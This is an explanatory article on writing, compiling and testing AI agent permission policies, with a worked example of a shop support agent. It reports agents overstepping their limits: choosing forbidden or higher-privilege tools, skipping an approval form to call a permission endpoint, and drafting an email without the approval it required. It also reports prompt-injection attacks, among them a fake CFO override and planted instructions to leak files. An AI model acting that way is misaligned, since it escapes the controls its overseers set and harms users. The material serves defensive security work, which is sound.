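# Testing AI agent permissions in simulation before live use, with declarative policy specifications

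## Why an agent's permissions are tested before live use

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and calling tools step by step. A tool call is a request for one action, such as reading a file or issuing a refund, with arguments that specify details such as which file to read or which order to refund and for how many dollars. The model only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside services. The tools run on credentials, and the agent can access anything those credentials allow unless something stops it.

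Some developers write down what an agent may do in a formal policy, compile the policy into the settings of the systems the agent uses, and test the result in simulation before the agent is used on live systems. For example, an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers' tickets. The agent may read the orders of the customer whose ticket is open and refund up to $200 per order, but it may not send customer data to outside addresses.

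### Permissions and instructions

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between authority, permission and approval. Authority is everything that a user, agent or service may access and bring about. A user who delegates work to an agent grants it part of her own authority under stated conditions. A permission is one unit of a policy and allows one specific operation. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step. The survey also distinguishes between having a tool and being allowed to use it. For example, the support agent's refund tool accepts any amount, but the policy determines whether a $350 refund is allowed.

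The policy is enforced outside the model, by a component called the enforcement point that intercepts each tool call. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes how security engineers have long divided this work between two components. The enforcement point passes the request to a decision point, which looks up the relevant rules and returns grant or deny, and the enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. If the support agent requests a $350 refund, the decision point finds the $200 limit and returns a denial, whatever led the agent to make the request. The enforcement point then blocks the refund, and the model receives an error message it can respond to.

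A developer in a hurry may put the three rules into the system prompt instead, the standing instructions that the model receives before it starts work. Baracaldo's name for this is "Pretty Please" policy enforcement, and her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. Such a prompt has its uses, since it steers the agent toward plans that will not end in a refusal. But it enforces nothing. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that prompting makes violations less likely and offers no mechanism to stop one once the model has chosen it. (Two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company that makes such a mechanism, but the point stands without them.)

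Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested three models on 200 adversarial tasks in which the agent was not authorized to use the most relevant tool. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of tasks. With a system prompt that listed every authorized tool by name and prohibited all others, the rate fell to 4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool. When a proxy between the agent and its tools hid the forbidden ones and checked every call again, the rate was zero, which the proxy's design guarantees.

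The percentages deserve little weight because all three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the main test forced them to choose a tool, so they could not decline. When Uppala removed that constraint and tested 100 requests that no authorized tool could satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99 percent of cases with the prompt alone, compared with 13 percent for Llama. The shop's owner wants to know that no refund above $200 can leave the account. A good model may well follow a written rule nearly always, but even a very low violation rate cannot establish that such a refund is impossible.

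Training also reduces overstepping without eliminating it. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to stay within the authority each task required, which cut the share of events in which it overstepped from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. They still recommend using the method in addition to permission gates and sandboxes.

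### Too much and too little

A rule enforced outside the model applies even when it is a bad rule, so it can allow harm or block work that the agent is there to do. A check that looks at each refund separately will pass two $150 refunds on the same order, and the shop will pay out $300 despite a $200 limit. A rule against emailing outside addresses will stop the agent from sending a customer her own receipt if "outside" means everything beyond the shop's own domain. An access request specifies who wants to do what, to which resource, and in which circumstances. The permit set is all the access requests that a policy allows, and the refund check makes it too large while the address rule makes it too small.

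The traditional guide for setting permissions is the principle of least privilege. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *least privilege* as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum that their assigned tasks require. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to agents at several levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the call may carry, how much of the output goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The support agent's rules mostly restrict arguments (whose orders, how many dollars, which address), so a list of permitted tools could not express them. The same paper proposes that evaluators count false denials and the burden on users, as well as the attacks that a mechanism stops.

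In practice, an agent typically has access to every tool, whether the task needs it or not, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Part of the reason is that the access an agent needs keeps changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant on GitHub whose user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but an older, broad access token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. A token with read access to only that repository would be much safer, but it would be insufficient as soon as the user asked the agent to fix a broken build.

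The usual solution is to start with narrow permissions and have the agent ask a person to approve each extension. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a reviewer who approves requests that often is weak protection against a harmful one.

A wrongly blocked call soon comes to light because it produces an error message and then a complaint, whereas a needless permission goes unnoticed until somebody uses it. In another vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, identities used only 1 percent of the permissions they held. People and fixed programs can leave the other 99 percent unused for years, but an agent may try them when its first attempt at a task fails.

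### Why an agent's requests are hard to foresee

An auditor can read a fixed program's code, list the calls it makes, and permit only those. An agent's calls can't be listed in advance because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, its control flow is determined only at runtime, by natural-language text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just read. Kaptein and colleagues add that the same agent may take different steps, and a different number of them, each time it runs the same task. The developer therefore can't predict which permissions the agent will need or what it will do with the rest, and is more likely to grant too few or too many.

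In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who has built enterprise assistants, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file access requests, the forms employees use to ask to see a restricted resource. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, with no instruction to do so and no attacker involved, the assistant skipped the form and tried the permission endpoint, the interface the application uses to change who can see what.

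Vuppala would restrict what the assistant can do rather than try to make it less eager. The application should recognise the assistant as the caller and refuse the change, whatever prompted the call. A separate service, using a credential the assistant never sees, should make the change once the designated person has approved it. Before release, he would run the same request in three ways. The first run follows the approval path to the end. The second repeats the urgent wording and lets the assistant try to grant access directly, which must fail and leave the employee's access unchanged. The third simulates a timeout after the system has saved the request, to confirm that a retry does not create a second one.

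This is one practitioner's recollection, with no model named and no log published, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. It tested eleven models on 544 scenarios, each with a task and six mock tools, three of lower privilege and three of higher. Any one of the tools could do the task. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios while adequate lower-privilege ones were still available. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10 percent.

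Yang and colleagues made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as connection failures, that had nothing to do with privilege. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An ordinary outage can therefore change which permissions an agent uses, and few people write policies with outages in mind. The agents broke no rules, since they were allowed to use all six tools. The scenarios were also short and artificial, with tools more interchangeable than real ones tend to be. Even so, the results are good evidence against granting spare permissions on the assumption that the agent won't use them.

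Hostile text makes prediction even harder. A support ticket can contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the harm may come from a combination of steps that each look harmless. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an email to an outside address. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, concludes that a support agent that reads both customers' email and customer records should have no open outbound path. The shop's third rule is a milder version of his advice.

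### Two things called simulation

If nobody can list an agent's calls in advance, the alternative is to test its permissions by trying them out. Two quite different ways of doing this are usually called "simulation".

Request simulation checks what the policy would return for an access request, without running an agent or taking any action. The tester submits refund requests for $200 and $201, and requests to read the open ticket's orders and a stranger's orders, then compares each response with the intended one. Behavioural simulation shows what an agent tries to do when given a task. The tester puts the agent in a mock shop with invented customers, one of whom angrily demands $350, and records every call. The study by Yang and colleagues uses behavioural simulation, and it does not show whether any particular policy is correct.

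Neither method can replace the other. A request simulation can cover a refund that no agent has yet attempted, but only if somebody thinks to test it. In Vuppala's case, nobody had expected a form-filing assistant to access the permission endpoint. A behavioural simulation can reveal such surprises, but a run with no unauthorized effects is ambiguous. The policy may have stopped the bad calls, or the agent may have made none during that run and the policy would have allowed them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to examine both observed behaviour and the unauthorized effects that remain possible.

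### From written rule to live agent

The work falls into five stages, in this order:

1. Write the policy. The developer states the rules in a policy language, usually a declarative one, which means that the rules state what is allowed and leave to the system how to enforce it.
2. Compile it. A program translates the rules into a target configuration, the concrete settings of real systems, such as cloud roles, file permissions or network rules. The ban on outside addresses might become a firewall rule together with a restriction on the mail tool.
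3. Check the policy's answers by request simulation, before any agent is involved.
4. Run the agent in a mock environment under the policy. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at Gartner, recommends in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that this environment be separate from production systems, and warns testers to look for open ports and back doors that lead out of it.
5. Release gradually. Kaptein and colleagues advise starting with a dry run, in which the system evaluates the policy and logs its answers without enforcing them.

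The checks that take the least effort come first, and real customers aren't involved until the end. In practice, developers will go through the stages more than once. If the mock runs show that the support agent cannot answer half its tickets without looking up a delivery, someone has to write a new rule, then compile and check it like the old ones. The fourth stage in particular can give misleading results, because the agent may recognise the simulator and behave differently, or the mock shop may differ from the real one in a way that matters.

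Most published work covers one or two of the stages. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) covers writing and compiling. It presents Omega, a platform whose compiler turns a declarative agent policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing decision engine. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found 11 with some formal basis for their policies and none that verified enforcement. A good result at one stage doesn't show that the others are correct. For example, a compiler can accurately translate a refund limit that the developer got wrong.

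## Writing permissions in a typed policy language

The support agent's three rules would be clear enough to a new employee, but they aren't precise enough for a program to enforce. "Refund up to $200 per order" doesn't specify whose orders the agent may refund, or whether the limit applies to each refund or to their total. A policy language requires the developer to specify whose orders the rule covers. Limits on a total are harder to express, and several newer languages try to handle them.

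### The shop's rules in Cedar

Amazon developed Cedar, an open-source policy language, and uses it in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A gateway in AgentCore checks tool calls against the developer's Cedar policies. An access request in Cedar has four parts: the principal (here the support agent), the action (such as issuing a refund), the resource (such as order 1042) and the context (circumstances such as the refund amount).

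The developer starts with the schema, which declares what kinds of principals, resources and actions exist and what type each attribute has. For the shop it could look like this:

```
entity Agent;
entity Customer;
entity Order { customer: Customer };
entity Mailbox { external: Bool };

action ReadOrder appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Order],
  context: { ticketCustomer: Customer }
};
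action Refund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Order],
  context: { ticketCustomer: Customer, amount: Long }
};
action SendEmail appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Mailbox],
  context: { hasCustomerData: Bool }
};
```

`Long` is a whole number and `Bool` is true or false. The policy itself takes four statements:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"ReadOrder", resource)
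when { resource.customer == context.ticketCustomer };

permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { resource.customer == context.ticketCustomer
       && context.amount <= 200 };

permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"SendEmail", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when { resource.external && context.hasCustomerData };
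```

Cedar denies requests by default and allows one only if at least one permit statement matches it. If the agent tries to delete an order, the request fails even though no rule mentions deletion. A matching forbid statement overrides every permit, so the fourth statement above blocks emails that would carry customer data outside, even though the third permits all email.

These two principles give an exact definition of the permit set. Let M(s) be the set of requests that statement s matches, given the shop's current data about its orders and mailboxes. Then:

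```
permit set = (union of M(s) over all permit statements)
             minus (union of M(s) over all forbid statements)
```

The order of the statements therefore makes no difference, a new permit can never block a request, and a new forbid can never allow one. A security team can add a forbid statement and know that no permit a colleague writes later will override it.

The policy relies on two context values, `ticketCustomer` and `hasCustomerData`, that the model must not be allowed to make up. If the model filled in `ticketCustomer`, hidden instructions in a ticket could get it to name a different customer and read that customer's orders. The shop's own software has to take that value from the ticket system, which is easy. Determining whether an email contains customer data is much harder, and Cedar uses whatever value of `hasCustomerData` it receives.

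### What the type checker can catch

Before deployment, Cedar's type checker compares the policy with the schema. If the developer misspells an attribute as `context.ammount`, the checker reports that refund requests have no such attribute. If she writes `context.amount <= "200"`, it reports that she is comparing a number with text.

Such mistakes are dangerous because Cedar skips any statement that produces an error during evaluation. An error in the refund permit stops all refunds, and somebody soon complains. But if the developer types `resource.externl` in the forbid statement and skips the type check, Cedar skips the ban whenever the error occurs. The broad email permit then allows the agent to send the customer data out, and the agent keeps running normally.

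A limit of 2,000 instead of 200 passes the type checker, since both are whole numbers. A limit in the wrong unit also passes, so if the refund tool counts in cents, `200` means two dollars. The policy above mistakenly permits a refund of minus $500, which a carelessly written tool might treat as a charge to the customer. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that Cedar's evaluation algorithm is formally verified. That verification covers how Cedar applies a rule, not whether the rule is right. Finding a wrong limit takes test requests or a solver, and someone who knows what the limit should be.

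### Two refunds of $150

The policy above still allows two $150 refunds on one order, because a Cedar decision depends only on the request and the data that comes with it. If the agent repeats a request with the same data, Cedar returns the same decision every time. A stateless policy allows a sequence of requests exactly when each request, taken alone, is in the permit set. Lowering the limit to $100 would not prevent the overpayment, because the agent could reach the same total with more refunds.

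One remedy is to put the history into the data. The shop can add an attribute for the amount already refunded on each order and change the condition to `resource.refunded + context.amount <= 200`. The second refund of 150 then fails because the total would be 300. This is probably the sensible first choice for a limit like this one, but the shop's database must update before the next decision, or two simultaneous requests could both be checked against a refunded amount of zero. Somebody must also foresee each kind of history that matters and maintain an attribute for it. The email rule, for example, would need a record of whether anything in a draft came from a customer's file, which an ordinary shop database doesn't hold.

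A stateful policy, whose answer depends on what the agent has already done, moves this bookkeeping into the policy system.

### Tracing where an email's contents came from

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a redesign of their earlier system PCAS. Its policies are in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event and draws an edge from each event to the later ones that may depend on it. The rules run over this graph. The shop's ban on sending out customer data could take three lines:

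```
HasSecret(e) :- ReadsCustomerRecord(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is labelled as having a secret if it reads a customer record or depends on another event with that label. The second condition is recursive, so the label carries through any number of steps. Suppose the agent reads an order, summarises it, and puts the summary in an email to an outside address. The order has the label, and the summary and email inherit it because each depends on the step before. When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE holds the call, derives `Deny`, and returns an explanation that the agent can act on. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission.

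FORGE can't determine which parts of its input a model used, so it treats each message from the model as depending on everything in the model's history. Once the support agent has opened an order, every later email in that conversation counts as containing customer data, even one that only confirms receipt of a ticket. Extra dependencies are safer than missing ones, which would let data escape, but they can cause a policy to restrict harmless messages.

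Palumbo and colleagues measured that drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain text meant to divert an agent from its user's task. They ran a GPT-4o agent five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. One policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks consequential calls once untrusted text is in the agent's context. Their own provenance policy checks whether the user asked for an individual action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. In all the configurations below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

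| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model picks the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The FIDES policy stopped nearly every attack but also more than half of the ordinary work. The provenance policy did about as well against attacks, but under it the agent still failed a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one might recover from more of the denials. The comparison is still informative because both policies were tested with the same model, tasks and enforcement system.

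In a smaller test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document containing instructions, presented as a compliance audit, to send top-secret files to an outside address. When the only safeguard was a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the files in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it sent none and still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

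FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses the monitor. A rule against second refunds might also miss a refund that another agent is issuing at the same moment. Before a decision, FORGE waits until it has recorded all the events that the call depends on, but the other agent's refund is not among them.

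### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language built around budgets, which can include refund limits. Each Agenra permission specifies an action, the resources it covers, the arguments it allows, and a quota, which is the number of times the agent may use the permission. The shop could grant one refund of at most $200 on order 1042, and a second request for $150 would fail because the quota is used up. But the quota limits the number of refunds, not the total amount refunded. If the shop raises it to two so that the agent can make two honest refunds of $50, the agent can again make two of $150.

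Every call needs a matching permission in each of two lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's own limits. The monitor checks each list in the order the developer wrote it and deducts from the quota of the first matching permission that has any left. It deducts before the tool runs and does not restore the quota if the tool fails, because after a timeout nobody knows whether the money has moved.

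Widening a permission in Agenra can block a request that was previously allowed, which cannot happen in Cedar. Suppose an agent has to delete file A and then file B, and its permission list contains one deletion of B followed by one deletion of A. The task succeeds. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and the agent can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A twice, which the original list did not allow.

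A better way of choosing which permission to count a call against would not fully solve this. Say one permission covers a single call to A or B, another covers a single call to A or C, and the agent calls A first. Using up the first permission leaves none for B, and using up the second leaves none for C, so the right choice depends on which call comes next.

Agenra therefore checks whether a policy revision preserves existing work, meaning that the new policy admits every call sequence the old one admits. Listing all the sequences is impractical, so the checker looks for a correspondence between the old counters and the new ones. Whenever the old policy can charge a call, the new one must be able to charge it too, and the counters must still correspond afterwards. By induction, the new policy then admits the old policy's sequences of any length. The proof assistant Lean verifies the correspondence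 in about a tenth of a second.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. The checker certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that lost some. They wrote the revisions themselves, so the score doesn't predict performance on changes that developers make in practice. One change came from a real project, Dyad, an open-source app builder whose developers had raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. The checker certified it, but only for a simplified model, because Dyad returns quota when a message fails and resets it after a time, and Agenra does neither.

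A certified change can still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent may email the public part of a report to one recipient once. Raising the quota to two preserves every existing workflow but also allows a second email. Agenra can look for such effects by searching every sequence of events up to a given length, using tool results that the developer supplies. With six tools, a search up to six events took under a second, but one up to eight events took about two and a half minutes and 12 million steps, so the method is practical only for short tasks.

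The trials with live agents provide little evidence that the language itself is beneficial. On 20 runs with fixed attacks, a Qwen-based agent sent the unredacted report 15 times without a guard and never with Agenra, but a guard the researchers wrote by hand also stopped every attempt. In separate tests on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, with or without a guard. Agenra's advantage over a handwritten guard is that its rules can be analyzed before a change goes live.

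The trials also exposed a missing rule. The policy required public content and the right recipient, but it didn't require the text to come from the report. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the agents' calls, five emails with other content passed. A new rule on the origin of the text rejected all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways of delivering the report. The missing rule didn't invalidate the proofs about the monitor, because they concern the enforcement of whatever rules the developer installs.

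### Tools that do more than they declare

Policies also depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. In one of Agenra's tests, a tool that deletes files in batches was registered with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor let through an undeclared deletion. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) first gathers facts about each tool from its description, a trace of its system calls, a run against mock services, and its source code where available. A mismatch, such as a network connection that the description doesn't mention, becomes a fact that the policy can use.

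ToolGuardian's rules are written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language related to Datalog. They apply both when deciding whether to admit a tool and when the agent calls it during a task. Some rules restrict combinations of tools. Reading sensitive local data and sending data over the network may each be acceptable alone, but ToolGuardian can block the send when it follows the read. For the shop, that means classifying sources (order records, tickets) and destinations (internal mailboxes, outside addresses) and forbidding certain pairs. This is coarser than tracing one email's contents through a graph, but it requires less of the software around the agent.

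Ravindran and Deochake tested admission on 16 tools, eight benign and eight malicious versions of real open-source tools with unchanged descriptions. With descriptions, system traces and mock runs, the rules classified 88 percent correctly. Adding source code lowered this to 81 percent. The source code helped the rules catch one more malicious tool but also led them to reject two benign ones that had powerful functions for good reasons. The 88 percent somewhat overstates how well the rules did, because the scoring counted "admit with restrictions" as admission, and all eight benign tools were restricted.

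For calls during a task, Ravindran and Deochake wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. The logic rules, ordinary Python code and a language model that read the policy as a prompt each got all 20 right. As they acknowledge, they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score mainly confirms that each version implements the intended policy. It gives no reason to prefer logic rules to Python. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the rules on combinations and undeclared effects, which at least indicates that those rules contributed to the result.

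### Making the agent write a program

All these systems judge an agent's calls one at a time. In language-based agent control, the agent has to write a program for its task in a typed language, and a type checker examines the whole program before any of it runs. The tools appear as functions whose types carry the policy. Reading an order might return a value of type `Private<Text>`, while the function that emails outside addresses accepts only `Public<Text>`:

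```
record = read_order("1042")       // Private<Text>
send_outside(address, record)     // rejected: needs Public<Text>
```

This program never starts, so it leaves no half-finished task behind. Only a redaction function that the developer trusts can turn private text into public text. Some type systems can also catch the repeated refund, because they let a program use certain values only once. If each refund consumes a token and the agent receives one token per order, a program that refunds an order twice fails the check.

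A refund's amount may depend on what the agent reads while the program is running, so the $200 limit will often still need a check at runtime. An agent that changes its plan after reading a reply has to write another program, and the checker has to keep a record of which tokens the previous one used. The redaction function is also a weak point, because its type is only the developer's promise that it removes what it should. GAAP, which *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviews, is close to this approach. It analyses the flow of information in code that the agent generates for its task.

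### Passing rights to a sub-agent

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. The support agent might start a sub-agent to look up a delivery, and that sub-agent doesn't need to issue refunds. Usually, a sub-agent's permit set must be a subset of its parent's. An enforcement point can guarantee this by evaluating both policies and allowing only what both allow. Even if a developer writes an overly generous policy for the sub-agent, the sub-agent can't do anything that its parent couldn't.

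Budgets need more care. Suppose the support agent has permission for one refund and copies that permission to two sub-agents. Neither sub-agent has more rights than its parent, but together they can issue two refunds. To keep the limit at one, the parent has to divide the budget, or all of them have to draw on one shared counter.

Approvals can spread in the same way. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. Its agents may query the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels only with a supervisor's approval and on behalf of a user with the right role. When these rules were only in prompts, agents based on GPT-4.1 made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials, compared with none under FORGE. FORGE ties each approval to one session of one agent, so every new delegation needs a fresh approval. FORGE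 blocked the agents 40 times, after which they asked for approval and tried again. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, but the mean time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with it.

Limiting a sub-agent's tools doesn't limit what it can learn from shared memory. Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to OpenClaw, a personal agent framework in which one agent can serve several people through separate messaging channels. The conversations draw on the same stored facts and daily logs, so one person's private information can turn up in another's chat. The policy therefore has to cover both the tools and what enters and leaves the memory.

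### From English to formal rules

Many people who know what an agent should be allowed to do cannot write Cedar or Datalog. Bedrock AgentCore lets developers describe a rule in English and have a model draft the Cedar, and FORGE can also start from a language model's translation. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the original text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. A policy with any of these errors can still pass a type checker. If the model dropped "whose ticket is open" from the shop's first rule, the result would be valid Cedar that lets the agent read every customer's orders.

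They recommend checking the English text and the formal rules against each other. Checking that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule catches missing rules, and checking that each rule has a basis in the text catches invented ones. Automatic analysis can then check for contradictions and redundant rules. A misstated condition is the hardest error to spot, because the requirement and the rule both exist and appear to match. Sometimes the English itself is ambiguous, and its author has to decide what it meant.

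Another experiment with FORGE, on τ²-Bench, gives some idea of how well translated rules work in practice. τ²-Bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks with hundreds of lines of written rules for an airline and a retailer. The researchers translated these rules into Datalog and ran three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each. The agents had the written rules in their prompts both with and without FORGE. When FORGE also enforced the translated rules, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most, rising from 63 to 77.5 percent on the airline tasks, apparently because the explanations given with denials helped it correct its mistakes.

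Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks, and the share of tasks that it completed in all four attempts fell from 76 to 68 percent. With only 50 tasks, the drop could be due to chance, or a faulty rule could have blocked correct actions. Some of the airline rules depend on facts that the system has to infer from the conversation. For example, one rule denies a booking with luggage unless the customer has asked for bags, so the system first has to recognise that she did. If it misreads the conversation, even a correctly written rule can produce the wrong decision.

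*How Agents Ask for Permission*, by Michael and Roesner, reviews 21 systems in which users can set an agent's permissions. Twelve of them try to spare users from writing formal rules. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, five predict a policy from the task or its context, and one predicts it from the user's earlier decisions. A partly different set of twelve enforces policies deterministically, meaning that no language model judges violations at runtime. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system combines low effort for users, a formal policy and deterministic enforcement.

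That conclusion seems too strong, because the review's own lists place FORGE in all three groups. Its general point may still be right, since someone who can read Datalog has to check FORGE's translated rules before anyone relies on them.

The review also looked at five commercial agents in May and June 2026, which mostly either ask the user about each action or leave the decision to a language model. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for a tool, but Claude still created an email draft without asking. It explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered them no way to set permissions for that browser. Because these products are closed and change often, the observations describe only how they behaved in those weeks and can't reveal their internal rules.

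Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of those six allow it only between sessions, so a user who notices halfway through a long task that she has granted too much would have to end the session to correct it. The commercial agents did better, although Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session.

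## Compiling the policy into system settings

A Cedar or Datalog policy has no effect until a running system enforces it. A gateway such as Bedrock AgentCore's can enforce a Cedar policy directly, but an agent that can run shell commands or open network connections can bypass the gateway. Operating systems and firewalls can restrict those actions, but they don't support Cedar, so a policy compiler translates the rules into settings they can enforce.

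The compiler takes the policy, the schema and a set of bindings, which connect the policy's names to specifics such as the Linux user that the support agent runs as, the address of the payment provider, and the field of the refund tool that holds the amount. It produces a target configuration, often several files for several systems. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* presents Omega, a platform whose compiler has a single target, Open Policy Agent. Omega's compiler turns each statement about permitted endpoints (tool servers or other agents), functions and arguments into a check on the fields of the agent's messages, written in Rego, Open Policy Agent's language.

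For the shop, a compiler might produce this Rego rule for the gateway:

```
allow if {
  input.tool == "refund"
  input.args.amount <= 200
  input.order.customer == input.ticket.customer
}
```

It might also produce a rule for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, which are groups of processes with their own files and network interface. This one (abridged) lets the agent's container connect to the gateway and to nothing else:

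```
kind: NetworkPolicy
spec:
  podSelector: { matchLabels: { app: support-agent } }
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector: { matchLabels: { app: tool-gateway } }
```

The Kubernetes rule doesn't mention refunds, orders or customers, because network rules deal only in containers, addresses and ports.

### What each target can enforce

| Target | What its rules can refer to | A use in the shop |
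|---|---|---|
| Operating-system users and file rights | The user, the file, and whether the user may read, write or execute it | Keep the agent from reading the payment provider's key |
| Container or virtual machine | The folders and network interfaces that exist inside it | Leave the customer database out altogether |
| Network rule | Source, destination and port | Block direct connections to outside servers |
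| Cloud role | An identity, an operation and a cloud resource | Allow reading the orders table but not deleting from it |
| Gateway in front of the tools | The tool, its arguments and any data that other software supplies | Enforce the $200 limit and the open-ticket condition |

A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a program's identity. Like most credentials, it grants the same permissions regardless of what the agent has done so far. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for the chat service Slack, which is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

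Operating-system targets are fast and predictable. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that Linux mechanisms such as SELinux evaluate a formal policy in constant time at each system call, and that the program under control cannot influence the result. It also argues that no comparable policy language exists for natural language in prompts, tool arguments and outputs, so current guardrails rely on language models as classifiers. The $200 limit avoids this problem because the amount is a number in a named field. No compiler can turn a check for customer data in the body of an email into an exact setting, because the body is free text.

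### Safety and completeness

Let P be the policy's permit set and T the set of requests that the configured target allows. A correct translation meets two conditions:

```
Safety:        T ⊆ P   (every request the target allows is in the permit set)
Completeness:  P ⊆ T   (the target allows every request in the permit set)
```

Neither condition is much use alone, because a target that blocks everything is safe and one that allows everything is complete. When both conditions hold, T equals P.

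An exact translation, meaning one that is both safe and complete, exists only if the policy gives the same answer to all requests that the target cannot distinguish. For example, a firewall cannot distinguish a $150 refund from a $350 refund, because both reach it as an encrypted connection to the payment provider. It has to treat them alike, but the policy allows the first and forbids the second, so no firewall setting can be both safe and complete for refunds.

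If it doesn't, the compiler can over-deny, over-allow or refuse. The best it can do in the first two cases is:

```
over-deny:   T = { r : every r' with o(r') = o(r) is in P }
over-allow:  T = { r : some  r' with o(r') = o(r) is in P }
```

The over-denying version permits the largest set of actions the target can enforce without including any the policy forbids, and the over-allowing version permits the smallest set that includes everything the policy allows. An over-denying firewall blocks the payment provider, so the agent can't issue any refunds. An over-allowing firewall opens the connection but doesn't limit the refund amount. If the compiler refuses, it stops with an error that names the rule and the target, and the developer has to find another way to enforce the rule. Refusing is the sensible default when no other target enforces the rule, because over-allowing produces no errors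 or complaints to alert the developer.

### Dividing the shop's rules

If one target allows more than the rule does, no harm results as long as another target on the same route applies the rule exactly. For example, a refund that has to pass both the gateway and the firewall gets through only if both allow it. The firewall can therefore let the gateway reach the payment provider for any refund, because the gateway enforces the $200 limit.

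An agent may have more than one route to the same effect, though, and then the routes add up:

```
T = union over all routes of (intersection of the checks on that route)
```

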